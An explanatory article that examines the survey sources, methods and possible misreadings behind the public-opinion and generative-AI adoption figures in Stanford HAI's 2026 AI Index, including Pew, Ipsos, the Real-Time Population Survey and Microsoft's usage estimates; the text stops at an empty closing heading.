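# Public trust, anxiety and the gap between experts and the public in the 2026 AI Index

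## What the AI Index is and where its opinion figures come from

The AI Index is a yearly report in which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gathers data on how well AI systems perform, who builds them, how much money goes into them, what governments do about them and what people think of them. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, another Stanford project. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters and more than 400 pages. A small staff writes it under a steering committee co-chaired by the computer scientists Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Most of the other members work at universities, and a few at companies that build or use AI, including Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

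The 2026 edition highlights three findings about the public. Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code or sound on request) had reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Across about 30 countries, 52% of respondents said AI products make them nervous. In the United States, 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

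Stanford ran none of the surveys behind these numbers. For the public opinion chapter, HAI's staff take other organizations' results, redraw the charts and write a commentary. For some other chapters they collect data themselves, such as counts of AI laws and of witnesses at congressional hearings, and the appendix describes their methods at length. Much of the public opinion chapter comes from Ipsos surveys, but the appendix covers these in two sentences that refer the reader to Ipsos's own reports for the method.

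The contributors to the opinion chapter include people connected to two of its sources: Matt Carmichael of Ipsos and Connacher Murphy, lead author of the main report on LEAP. Perrault also sat on the three-member board that advised Pew on the design, questionnaire and draft report of its survey of AI experts. Such ties are ordinary and no reason to distrust the survey results, but the AI Index is not independent confirmation of them. The 50-point gap on jobs, for example, comes from the same Pew survey whether a journalist cites Stanford or Pew.

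### The surveys in the chapter

Stanford HAI also publishes the chapter separately as *Public Opinion* (2026). The chapter's figures on worldwide attitudes come mostly from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the market research company Ipsos (2025). Its comparison of experts with the public comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Pew also supplied a later U.S. survey and a study of 25 countries (Pew Research Center, 2025).

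The chapter also draws on several smaller sources. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed people about AI at work. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects dated numerical forecasts from experts and the public. Elon University (2025), in North Carolina, polled Americans on what AI will do to human abilities. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) reports the results of a survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50). Google and Ipsos jointly surveyed people in 21 countries. The 53% adoption figure is in the economy chapter instead and comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, whose results Harvard's Project on Workforce publishes.

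| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | A headline figure in the AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Monitor, Ipsos | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, nearly all online and under 75 | 52% say AI products and services make them nervous |
| U.S. public, Pew Research Center | 12 to 18 August 2024 | 5,410 U.S. adults | 23% expect a positive impact on how people do their jobs |
| AI experts, Pew Research Center | 14 August to 31 October 2024 | 1,013 U.S.-based authors and presenters at AI conferences | 73% expect the same |
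| U.S. public, Pew Research Center | 9 to 15 June 2025 | 5,023 U.S. adults | 47% have heard "a lot" about AI |
| 25-country study, Pew Research Center | Spring 2025 (24 to 30 March in the U.S.) | Adults in 25 countries, 3,605 of them in the U.S. | A median of 53% trust the EU to regulate AI effectively |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | No dates in the Index; report of 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries, online | 58% of employees use AI at work regularly or semiregularly |
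| LEAP | No dates in the Index | AI experts and members of the public; no numbers in the Index | By 2030 generative AI will assist 18% of U.S. work hours (experts) or 10% (public) |
| Elon University | 17 to 20 July 2025 | 1,005 U.S. adults | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good to people's ability to reflect on their own thinking |
| CHIP50, Shorenstein Center | Published August 2025 | Nearly 21,000 U.S. adults, online | 41% fear federal AI rules will not go far enough, 27% that they will go too far |
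| Google and Ipsos | No dates in the Index; survey of 2026 | People in 21 countries; no numbers in the Index | 58% put advances in science and medicine ahead of protecting industries through regulation |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Waves of 2025, pooled | U.S. residents aged 18 to 64 | 53% use generative AI |

The populations in the third column are very different, which is easy to miss as the chapter moves from one chart to the next. They include employees in 47 countries, adults in 30 countries, and people who gave a talk at an AI conference. One chart also places results from the Elon poll beside expert figures from another source. *Poll*, Elon University's press release on the survey, compares the results with a separate report on expert views.

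### Samples, weights and margins

Pew Research Center's surveys of the U.S. public use a probability sample, meaning that Pew invites people at random and nearly everyone could be invited. Pew draws addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to each household, and asks the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. People without internet access can answer by telephone. In August 2024, 91% of the panelists Pew approached took part, but the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting people who ignored the first letter or later dropped out. Elon's poll also used a probability-based panel.

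In an opt-in online panel, by contrast, people sign up to take surveys and the pollster picks respondents from those who did. Ipsos interviews people on its own online platform, except in India, where it interviews mostly face to face. People who are rarely online cannot turn up in an online sample, which matters a lot where they are numerous. In 12 of the 30 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, Ipsos describes its respondents as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and recommends reading the results as the views of the more "connected" part of it. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about the Melbourne survey's respondents in Nigeria.

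Both kinds of survey then use weighting, which counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents are graduates, in a country where only 40% of adults are, and that 40% of the graduates and 60% of the others are nervous about AI. A plain count gives 46% nervous. Counting each graduate as 0.57 of a person and each non-graduate as two corrects the proportions and raises the result to 52%. The method works only if the non-graduates in the sample think like those outside it, which is harder to justify assuming for an opt-in panel. It also requires census-style figures for the population. No such figures exist for AI experts, so, as Pew Research Center explains, the expert answers are unweighted and represent only the experts who replied.

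Weighting within countries does not make the 52% a share of humanity. Ipsos averages the countries without regard to their size, so Singapore, with about 500 respondents, has the same pull on the result as India, with about 2,200. (Ipsos's own average is 53%. Stanford's is probably a point lower because HAI had figures for China too, where fewer than half were nervous.)

The margin of sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample instead of the whole population. For Pew's 5,410 adults, it is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Pew drew the sample many times, about 95 of every 100 samples would give a result within 1.6 points of the answer the whole population would give. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near one half, the margin in points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of *n*, so a sample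 four times as large has half the margin. This formula gives 1.3 points for Pew, and most of the difference from 1.6 comes from weighting.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Pew asked a random half of its sample, 2,709 people, the question about jobs, so the 23% has a margin of about 2 points, far smaller than the 50-point gap. For the AI Monitor, Ipsos gives a credibility interval, a similar range that relies on a statistical model instead of a random draw. It is 5 points either way for a sample of 500, so the shares of people who say they are nervous in Chile (60%) and Colombia (56%) are indistinguishable. Neither kind of margin accounts for people whom a panel never reaches or questions that respondents misunderstand.

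### The questions behind the headlines

Question wording can change a survey result much more than sampling error does. In Pew's August 2024 survey, which used the same panel in the same week for every question, 44% of U.S. adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, 23% expected a positive impact on how people do their jobs, and about one in six expected a positive impact on the United States as a whole. In the same survey, 24% thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, and 11% felt more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of Americans who are positive about AI.

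The available answers also affect the results. Pew let people answer "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose, while 51% said they were more concerned than excited. Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement in separate statements, so people could agree with both. In its 2025 survey, 64% of Americans agreed that AI products make them nervous and 38% that AI products make them excited. The difference between Pew's 51% and Ipsos's 64% is therefore not evidence that worry rose between 2024 and 2025.

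Surveys with similar wording can still produce different results. Pew and CHIP50 both gave people three options on AI regulation, which were that it goes too far, that it does not go far enough, and "not sure". In Pew's survey, 58% chose "not far enough", compared with 41% in CHIP50's. The surveys differ in date, panel and the rest of the question, and the published figures do not show which of these caused the 17-point gap.

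Pew Research Center asked people to look 20 years ahead and rate the impact they expected AI to have on several topics in the United States, including "How people do their jobs". Of the public, 5% answered "very positive" and 18% "somewhat positive", which together make up the 23% in the headline finding. Another 27% expected equally positive and negative effects, 36% expected negative ones, and 13% were not sure.

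The question is about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, not whether people like AI or how many jobs there will be. Pew asked about the number of jobs separately, and 64% of the public expected fewer. The two questions are easily confused. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that 73% of U.S. experts and 23% of the public view AI's impact "on the job market" positively. Stanford's own text makes this mistake easy. The main list of takeaways uses Pew's wording, but the chapter's highlights shorten it to "On jobs alone, the gap is 50 percentage points". HAI has since revised those highlights in the web version of Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), restoring "how people do their jobs" and correcting a misprinted forecast.

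The 52% is the share of respondents who agree with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Ipsos did not ask in that item what they were nervous about. Someone who dislikes customer service chatbots and someone who fears mass unemployment would both agree, and so might someone who is also excited about AI.

The 53% figure for generative AI adoption describes Americans of working age, though Stanford HAI calls it "population-level adoption" and The Decoder wrote of "the population". It is easy to confuse with three other figures, because 53% is also the median trust in the EU as a regulator, the share of employees in the Melbourne survey who trust AI for work, and Ipsos's own average for nervousness.

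### How old the figures are

HAI released the 2026 edition on 13 April 2026, the date of its summary article, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). By then the AI Monitor's answers were a year old. The answers behind the 50-point gap were older, since Pew finished interviewing the public on 18 August 2024, 20 months before publication, and closed the expert survey on 31 October 2024, about 18 months before. HAI labels the chart "Pew Research, 2025" after the year Pew published its report, although Pew collected the answers in 2024.

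Repetition makes old figures seem new. In June 2026, The Next Web (2026) presented the same expert survey alongside newer polling, though it did date the survey to 2024. Public awareness of AI had grown since then. In Pew's surveys, the share of U.S. adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The AI Index includes the June 2025 figure but has no newer expert answers to the question about jobs.

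## How many people use generative AI: the 53% figure

The 53% figure comes from a chart in the economy chapter of the AI Index that compares generative AI with the computer and the internet. The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, whose results appear on a website called the Generative AI Adoption Tracker, as the Project on Workforce's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home* explains. Three economists run the survey: Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard. The chart's footnote gives the respondents' ages as 18 to 64 but omits that they all live in the United States.

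### What counts as use

The survey has run online since 2020. It follows the structure and much of the wording of the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey that produces the US unemployment rate. In 2024 the economists added questions about generative AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) describes the method. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. People with a job are then asked whether they use it for work and whether they use it outside work, while people without a job are asked only whether they use it. Anyone who answers yes to any of these questions counts as a user.

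The questions set no minimum amount of use, so a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month and a programmer who works with it all day can both answer yes. In the first results, from August and November 2024, 39.6% of respondents were users: 9.2% had used generative AI every day in the previous week, 23.1% had used it on some days, and 7.3% had not used it that week.

The 53% is an average for 2025. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, put the rate at 48.0%, 51.9%, 54.5% and 55.9% in the four quarters of that year, which average 52.6%. In the same chapter's passage on the value of AI to consumers, Stanford HAI instead reports the rise over the year, from 48% to 56% of "U.S. adults".

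The sample excludes people over 64, who use generative AI much less, so a figure for all American adults would be lower than 53%. In early 2024, Pew found that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and up had tried ChatGPT.

The share for the whole world would be far lower than 53%, but many reports present the 53% as a global figure. A summary by SmarterX (2026) gives "53% global population adoption", and the blockchain company ZetaChain captioned its version of the chart, *Speed of AI Adoption by Technology*, with "53% global adoption". This cannot be right, because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, as Misra, Wang and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). 53% of humanity would therefore be about four in five of everyone online, including children. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use among the world's working-age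 population at 16.3% in the second half of 2025, less than a third of the supposed global figure.

### How reliable the survey is

The respondents come from the survey company Qualtrics's opt-in panel of about 15 million people. The economists weight the answers to match the CPS on age, education, employment, occupation and other characteristics. Even so, people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

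Bick and colleagues checked this against a Pew survey that included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. In the economists' own survey, in August and November that year, 29% used it. The match is reassuring, although the surveys were at least six months apart and "ever used" is a broader measure than "use". The economists also put their questions to a different online panel and got 40.7%, compared with 39.6% in the first, but this is weaker evidence because both panels might share the same bias.

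The order of the questions mattered more. Until August 2025, the survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. That month, Bick and colleagues asked a random group about use first. In this group, 88.4% had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% in the group that got the old order, and the share of users was also higher. The economists suspect that some people had said they hadn't heard of generative AI to finish the survey faster. Their correction raised the 2024 results by five to six points, equal to about half a year of growth at the recent pace. This is why the original version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives "nearly 40 percent" for late 2024, while the published version gives 45% from the same responses.

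### The comparison with the computer and the internet

Americans first answered CPS questions about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 2001. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the team reused the CPS questions in the same order, replacing the older technologies with generative AI. In 1984, respondents reported whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. The team changed "at home" to "outside your job" because people use generative AI on their phones.

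To compare how quickly people adopted each technology, the economists counted from the year of its first mass-market product. For the computer this is 1981, when IBM released its PC. For the internet it is 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. For generative AI it is 2022, the year of ChatGPT. The economists chose these dates partly on the basis of ChatGPT's answers to a prompt that they print in an appendix. Because the CPS has no internet figures before 2001, the early part of the internet curve comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that estimates use from the records of regulators and service providers. The ITU figures cover people of all ages, but they are close to the CPS figures in the years when both exist.

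| Technology | Year zero | Source of the early figures | Rate about three years in | Time to reach 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1981 | CPS, ages 18 to 64 | 20% (1984) | About 15 years |
| Internet | 1995 | ITU, all ages | About 28% (1998) | About 6 years |
| Generative AI | 2022 | Real-Time Population Survey, ages 18 to 64 | 53% (average of 2025) | About 3 years |

Some of these values are interpolations. Bick and colleagues give 20% for the internet in year two and 60% in year seven, and a straight line between the two gives 28% in year three and 53% in year six. They describe a steady rise for the computer, from 20% in year three to 70% in year 22.

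The ranking does not depend much on the start dates. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. Generative AI would lose its lead over the internet only if its adoption were counted from around 2019, when no chatbot of this kind was available to the public.

Cost is a more serious problem for the comparison. In 1984 a household had to buy an expensive computer, and in the late 1990s getting online took a modem and a paid subscription. ChatGPT is free to try and runs on devices people already own. If price explains much of the difference in speed, generative AI's lead should be much larger at home, where people pay for themselves, than at work, where the employer pays. The first results fit this. Outside work, 34% used generative AI after two years, compared with 5% for the computer after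 three. At work the rates were close, at 27% and 25%. After the correction for question order, generative AI is ahead at work too, but by a smaller margin than overall.

Generative AI did spread faster, as the chart shows, but that speed is weak evidence of how much people value it. A household that bought a computer in 1984 spent a lot of money on it, while typing a question into a free website takes a minute. Generative AI could also spread through the internet, which already existed. It would be fairer to compare it with another free online service, such as web search or a social network, but the chart doesn't include one.

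"Use" is equally vague for all three technologies, since the CPS also asked a yes-or-no question about computers. But people who answer yes may spend very different amounts of time using each technology. Among people who used generative AI for work in late 2024, 21% spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it, and 32% spent an hour or more. A secretary with a word processor in 1984 probably spent much of the day using it. People can also use generative AI without noticing, for instance when a search engine writes a summary above its results, so some of those who answer no may have used it.

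### Why the United States is also at 28.3%

The same highlight in the AI Index gives two adoption rates for generative AI, 53% and 28.3%, and both describe the United States in 2025. The 28.3%, listed as 24th in the world, is Microsoft's estimate for the second half of the year, when the survey behind the 53% averaged about 55%. A reader who mistakes the 53% for a world average will wrongly conclude that Americans use generative AI about half as much as everyone else.

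Stanford HAI calls Microsoft's figures "survey-based", but Microsoft does not ask anyone anything. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, explain how the company builds the estimate from records of what people do on Windows computers:

1. Microsoft takes the users who have not switched off the sharing of diagnostic data and counts how many visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. As Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out, the 90 minutes refer to all tracked activity and not to time spent on AI.
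2. In countries where unusually few users share their data, Microsoft mixes the local figure with the world average. The fewer people share, the more the world average counts.
3. It multiplies the result by a measure of access to computers. This measure starts from the number of active Windows devices, scales it up by Windows' share of the market, and divides by the population aged 15 to 64.
4. It adds phones, on the assumption that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic, and subtracts an estimate of the people it has counted twice.

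Suppose that 20% of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and that the country's score for computer access is 0.9. The share of the population using AI on a computer is then 18%. If mobile traffic is three quarters of desktop traffic, Microsoft puts use on phones at 13.5%. Microsoft treats the two kinds of use as independent, so it estimates that 18% of 13.5%, or 2.4%, of the population do both. Subtracting this overlap from the combined 31.5% gives a final estimate of about 29%.

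Several differences in method could make Microsoft's figure lower than the survey's. The survey counts whatever respondents regard as generative AI, including features inside other software, which 14% said they used in late 2024. Microsoft counts visits to a fixed list of services. People who use ChatGPT only on a phone don't appear in the Windows data, and Microsoft adjusts for them only by using the general ratio of mobile to desktop traffic. If phones account for a larger share of Americans' AI use than of their other web use, the estimate is too low. Microsoft also assumes that owners of Apple computers behave like Windows users.

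The survey's lack of a minimum does not fully explain why its figure is higher than Microsoft's. The survey's late 2024 figure for people who had used generative AI in the previous week was 32%, before the correction for question order. Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025 was lower, at 26.3%.

The two sources show similar growth, although their levels differ. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's figure for the United States rose from 26.3% to 33.0%, and the survey's rose from about 50% to 61.8%. Both increased by roughly a quarter, as would be expected if Microsoft's method misses a fairly constant share of users. The survey is the better guide to how many Americans use generative AI, because it is based on people's own answers and its results roughly match Pew's. Microsoft's estimates are more useful for comparing countries, because they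 use the same method for all of them.

Even then, the exact ranks are uncertain. Microsoft's users in parts of Europe are especially likely to withhold their data, and mixing in the world average of about 15% lowers the estimates for countries where use is above it. Some European countries may therefore belong higher in the ranking, which would push the United States down. At 24th, the United States is in the top sixth of the 147 economies Microsoft covers, not in the "lower half", as Stanford HAI writes. The mistake probably comes from the accompanying chart, which shows only the top 30. The text on the same pages also mistakenly gives the United Arab Emirates 54%, where the chart has 64%, and swaps the averages for Europe and North America, which are 22% and 27% in Microsoft's paper.

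### Employees in 47 countries

In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 58% of employees used AI at work regularly or semiregularly, and India and Nigeria had the highest rates of use. The ranking is very different in Microsoft's data for the first half of 2025, where India was at 14.2% and Nigeria at 8.7%, far behind Norway (45.3%) and France (40.9%).

Differences in who was counted could explain much of this. The Melbourne survey was online, and its figures on use at work cover only employees. Microsoft's figures cover everyone aged 15 to 64, including farmers, people without a job and people who have never been online. In a hypothetical poor country, 10% of adults work in offices, and 80% of them use AI, compared with 5% of everyone else. In a rich country, half of all adults work in offices, and 50% of them use AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. The share of all adults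 who use AI is 12.5% in the poor country and 30% in the rich one. An online survey that reaches mainly office workers will find about 80% in the poor country and 50% in the rich one, so the survey and the figures for all adults can rank the two countries in opposite orders and both be correct.

Microsoft's data allow a partial test, because Misra and colleagues also divide each country's estimate by the share of its people who are online. This raises Pakistan's figure from 10% to 33%, but Germany's only from 27% to 28%, because nearly everyone there is online. In the 15 economies with the least internet access, among those Microsoft could measure individually, an average of 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. Part of the enthusiasm in the Melbourne survey may therefore be real but limited to people with internet access.

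This test has weaknesses too. Microsoft gives every country a minimum score of 0.1 for computer access, which can inflate the figures for the poorest countries. The test barely works for Nigeria, because Microsoft's 8.71% is an average for a group of countries with too little data. Ghana, Mali, Niger and at least seven others have exactly the same figure. Dividing such an average by a country's own internet access can give absurd results. In Burundi, 55% of people online supposedly use AI, nearly the same share as in Singapore. So comparing the Melbourne survey with Microsoft's 8.71% does not compare two measurements of Nigeria.

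The employees' 58% is also higher than comparable American figures. TechInformed, citing economists at the St. Louis Fed, reports that 43% of US workers used AI on the job in January 2026. Surveys of companies have found much lower rates. The US Census Bureau's business survey put AI adoption at 5.4% in February 2024. Bick and colleagues think such surveys miss employees who use the tools on their own initiative. The Census Bureau's question was also narrow. Until November 2025, it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), so a company whose staff used ChatGPT for emails might well have answered no. The question now covers any business function.

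Even surveys that use the same questions across countries tend to leave out the places where the uncertainty is greatest. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), for example, covers five European countries, the United States, Argentina, Japan and Australia. It covers no countries in Africa or South Asia, where Microsoft estimates the lowest use.

### Adoption in 2026

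In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly series by Bick and colleagues, the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI is now well above 53%. It was 57.9% in the first quarter of 2026 and 61.8% in the second, 17 points higher than in the third quarter of 2024. The latest quarterly increase, almost four points, matches the largest so far. Use is highest among younger people, although young adults are also among the more worried about AI.

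Stricter measures of use give lower figures, but these are rising too. According to Poleg, who charts the tracker's results, nearly four in ten employed adults used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly three in ten in late 2024. Much of this use is light. In late 2024, generative AI assisted only 1% to 7% of all work hours. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

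Microsoft published the newest global estimates on 21 September 2026. According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news article, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter, up from 17.8% in the first. The United States had climbed to 21st place, at 33.0%. South Korea had risen fastest, to 40.6%, from 30.7% in the second half of 2025.

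The gap in AI use between developed and developing countries is growing. From the first quarter of 2026 to the second, use rose from 27.5% to 28.8% in developed countries and from 15.4% to 16.2% in developing ones. Microsoft's researchers attribute the gap to unequal access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

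## Nervousness and optimism in 30 countries: the Ipsos AI Monitor

People in developed countries use generative AI more than people elsewhere, but most of them are less enthusiastic about it. The main evidence on public mood comes from the AI Monitor, for which Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. The sample included about 500 people in each of 18 countries, 1,000 in each of ten others, 2,000 in Japan and 2,200 in India. The Indian respondents all lived in urban areas and came from the better-off social classes.

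Nearly all the interviews were online, so the survey provides little information about the poor. South Africa is the only African country included. The four Southeast Asian countries in the survey rank highest on most measures of optimism, but they are also among the 12 countries where the sample leans towards the "connected" part of the population.

### Three separate statements

In the first edition, Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), respondents read that AI means "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". They then agreed or disagreed with statements about products and services that use AI. Three statements in the 2025 edition are most relevant here: that these products and services make the respondent nervous, that they make the respondent excited, and that they have more benefits than drawbacks.

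A person can agree with all three statements, and many people must have done so. In Thailand, 58% of respondents were nervous and 79% were excited. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% were both. By the same arithmetic, since 78% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, at least 15% agreed with all three statements, and the true share is probably much larger.

Nervousness can rise without optimism falling. Across the 30 countries, national levels of nervousness and excitement are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Excitement and "more benefits than drawbacks" have a correlation of about 0.96, so at the country level they measure nearly the same thing.

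### Whether nervousness is growing

Stanford HAI writes in the public opinion chapter that "nervousness is growing". Its chart shows nervousness at 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which looks like one jump followed by little change.

The set of countries changed between editions, which could distort the trend. The first edition covered 28 countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Later editions dropped Russia and Saudi Arabia and added Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and others. China was in the published results for 2024 but not for 2023 or 2025. Averaging Ipsos's figures for only the 25 countries that appear in all four editions avoids this distortion.

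| | Late 2021 | Mid-2023 | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous, AI Index chart | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Nervous, average published by Ipsos | 39% | 52% | 50% | 53% |
| Nervous, the same 25 countries | 39.6% | 51.0% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Excited, the same 25 countries | Not asked | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| More benefits than drawbacks, the same 25 countries | 50.1% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

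Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reports a 12-point rise in nervousness across 24 countries. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, in November 2022. Nervousness rose in each of the 25 countries, by 24 points in Italy and 20 in France but only one in South Africa. The second survey also added a statement about excitement, which may have affected how people answered the one about nervousness, but hardly by enough to explain a rise this large.

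Nervousness has changed little since 2023. Ipsos (2024) called the two-point fall in 2024 "well within the margins" and asked whether worry had peaked or only reached a plateau. In 2025, nervousness rose in 18 of the 30 countries, fell in ten, and stayed the same in the United States and South Korea. If Ipsos's credibility intervals work like ordinary margins of error, sampling error in the change of a 30-country average should be roughly one point. The average's rise of about two points from 2024 to 2025 is therefore probably more than noise, but its rise of about one point since 2023 may not be.

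"Nervousness is growing" fairly describes both the latest year and the whole period since 2021, but nearly all of the growth had happened by mid-2023. In the United States, the share of people who were nervous was 52% in late 2021, 63% in 2023 and 64% in both 2024 and 2025.

HAI gives the latest rise in nervousness as 2 points in one passage and 3 in another. The difference seems to come from the unpublished Chinese figures for 2025. The chart includes them and shows a rise from 50% to 52%. The passage with the 3-point rise matches Ipsos's published averages, which went from 50% with China in 2024 to 53% without it in 2025. In that passage, HAI also reports a one-point fall in excitement, but excitement did not fall across the 30 countries of the 2025 edition. Ipsos's published average fell because it no longer included China, where 80% had been excited in 2024.

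#### India

HAI also singles out India, where nervousness rose by 14 points, the most of any country. This is correct, but nervousness there was unusually low in 2024. It fell from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, then rose to 65% in 2025, so the increase over two years was 7 points. The share of Indians with no opinion on this statement also fell, from about 18% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025. Among those with an opinion, nervousness rose from 62% to 72%, which is still a large increase.

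Changes in other countries are harder to interpret. Where Ipsos interviews 500 people a year, a change must exceed about 7 points to be clearly more than sampling error. The rises in Hungary (11 points), Chile (9) and Colombia (8) exceed that threshold. South Africa's fall of 7 points is borderline.

#### The benefits figure

Ipsos found that 56% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2025. HAI wrongly reports this share as 59%, up from 55% in 2024. Including the Chinese data cannot explain the difference, because even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average of the 31 countries would be only 57%. HAI may have made a copying error, since the same chart also reports that 55% of people trust other people not to discriminate, where Ipsos has 45%.

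Optimism about the benefits rose by 1.6 points across the same 30 countries, slightly less than nervousness did. HAI's first highlight begins "AI optimism is rising, but so is anxiety", which is true of the past year, though both changes are small. The longer trend is clearer in Germany and France, where the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 and 10 points respectively between late 2021 and 2025. Both countries started from a low level and were still below the average in 2025.

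### Where people are hopeful

HAI describes North American and European countries as generally less excited and more nervous than the rest. This is accurate for English-speaking countries. Continental Europeans are less excited than most but slightly less nervous than people in Southeast Asia.

| Countries (2025) | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 54% | 76% | 77% |
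| South Korea | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Türkiye | 58% | 67% | 66% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| South Africa | 47% | 61% | 64% |
| Six Latin American countries | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| Japan | 29% | 46% | 48% |
| Ten countries in continental Europe | 49% | 42% | 47% |
| Australia, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, United States | 64% | 37% | 44% |

These are simple averages of Ipsos's national figures, which vary within regions. Indonesians were less nervous (43%) than people in the other three Southeast Asian countries. In Europe, excluding Britain and Ireland, nervousness ranged from 40% in Poland to 55% in Hungary and Sweden.

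The table omits China because its 2025 results are unpublished except for those HAI reports. 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AI Index, reports that 84% of respondents in China were excited about AI, compared with 38% in the United States. Both figures were four points higher than a year earlier. In 2024, 34% of Chinese respondents were nervous, the lowest share in any country except Japan. The Chinese sample probably overrepresents city dwellers and graduates, a problem Ipsos warned about in its first Chinese sample.

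### Why countries differ

#### How people answer

Some of the difference may come from how people answer surveys. In some countries, respondents are more likely to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This could affect the AI Monitor's results because its main items are all agree-or-disagree statements.

Adding the shares for "nervous" and "excited" gives a rough idea of how much acquiescence matters. The total is 130 in India, 129 on average in Southeast Asia, 101 in the English-speaking countries, 91 in continental Europe and 75 in Japan. A high total doesn't prove acquiescence, because people with strong mixed feelings would also produce one. But Japan's low total is a reason not to read its 29% for "nervous" as calm. Japanese respondents tended not to agree with either statement, and about one in six had no opinion on the one about nervousness.

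If people in Southeast Asia are simply more likely to agree with survey statements, this should raise their figures for both excitement and nervousness and leave the difference roughly unchanged. Excitement exceeds nervousness by 22 points in Southeast Asia, while nervousness exceeds excitement by 7 points in continental Europe and 27 points in the English-speaking countries. The regions rank in the same order on excitement alone. A tendency to agree could explain why Southeast Asians appear more nervous than continental Europeans, but not why they are so much more excited.

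Answers to questions without an agreement scale show the same pattern. Ipsos asked whether AI would make people's health better, worse or no different over the next three to five years, and 60% of Indonesians chose "better", compared with 31% of Americans.

#### Who answers

A sample with too many educated people makes a country look more hopeful than it is. In the first edition, 59% of people with a high level of education saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with a low level. Nervousness hardly varied with education, at 40% and 41%. So the skewed samples in poorer countries probably overstate optimism but give roughly accurate figures for nervousness.

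If each country followed the global pattern, though, a sample made up entirely of highly educated people would be only 14 points more optimistic than one with none, which is less than half the 33-point gap between Southeast Asia and the English-speaking countries. South Koreans are also slightly more excited than Singaporeans (69% and 67%) and far less nervous (40% and 58%), even though Ipsos considers its South Korean sample representative of adults under 75.

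#### What people expect and whom they trust

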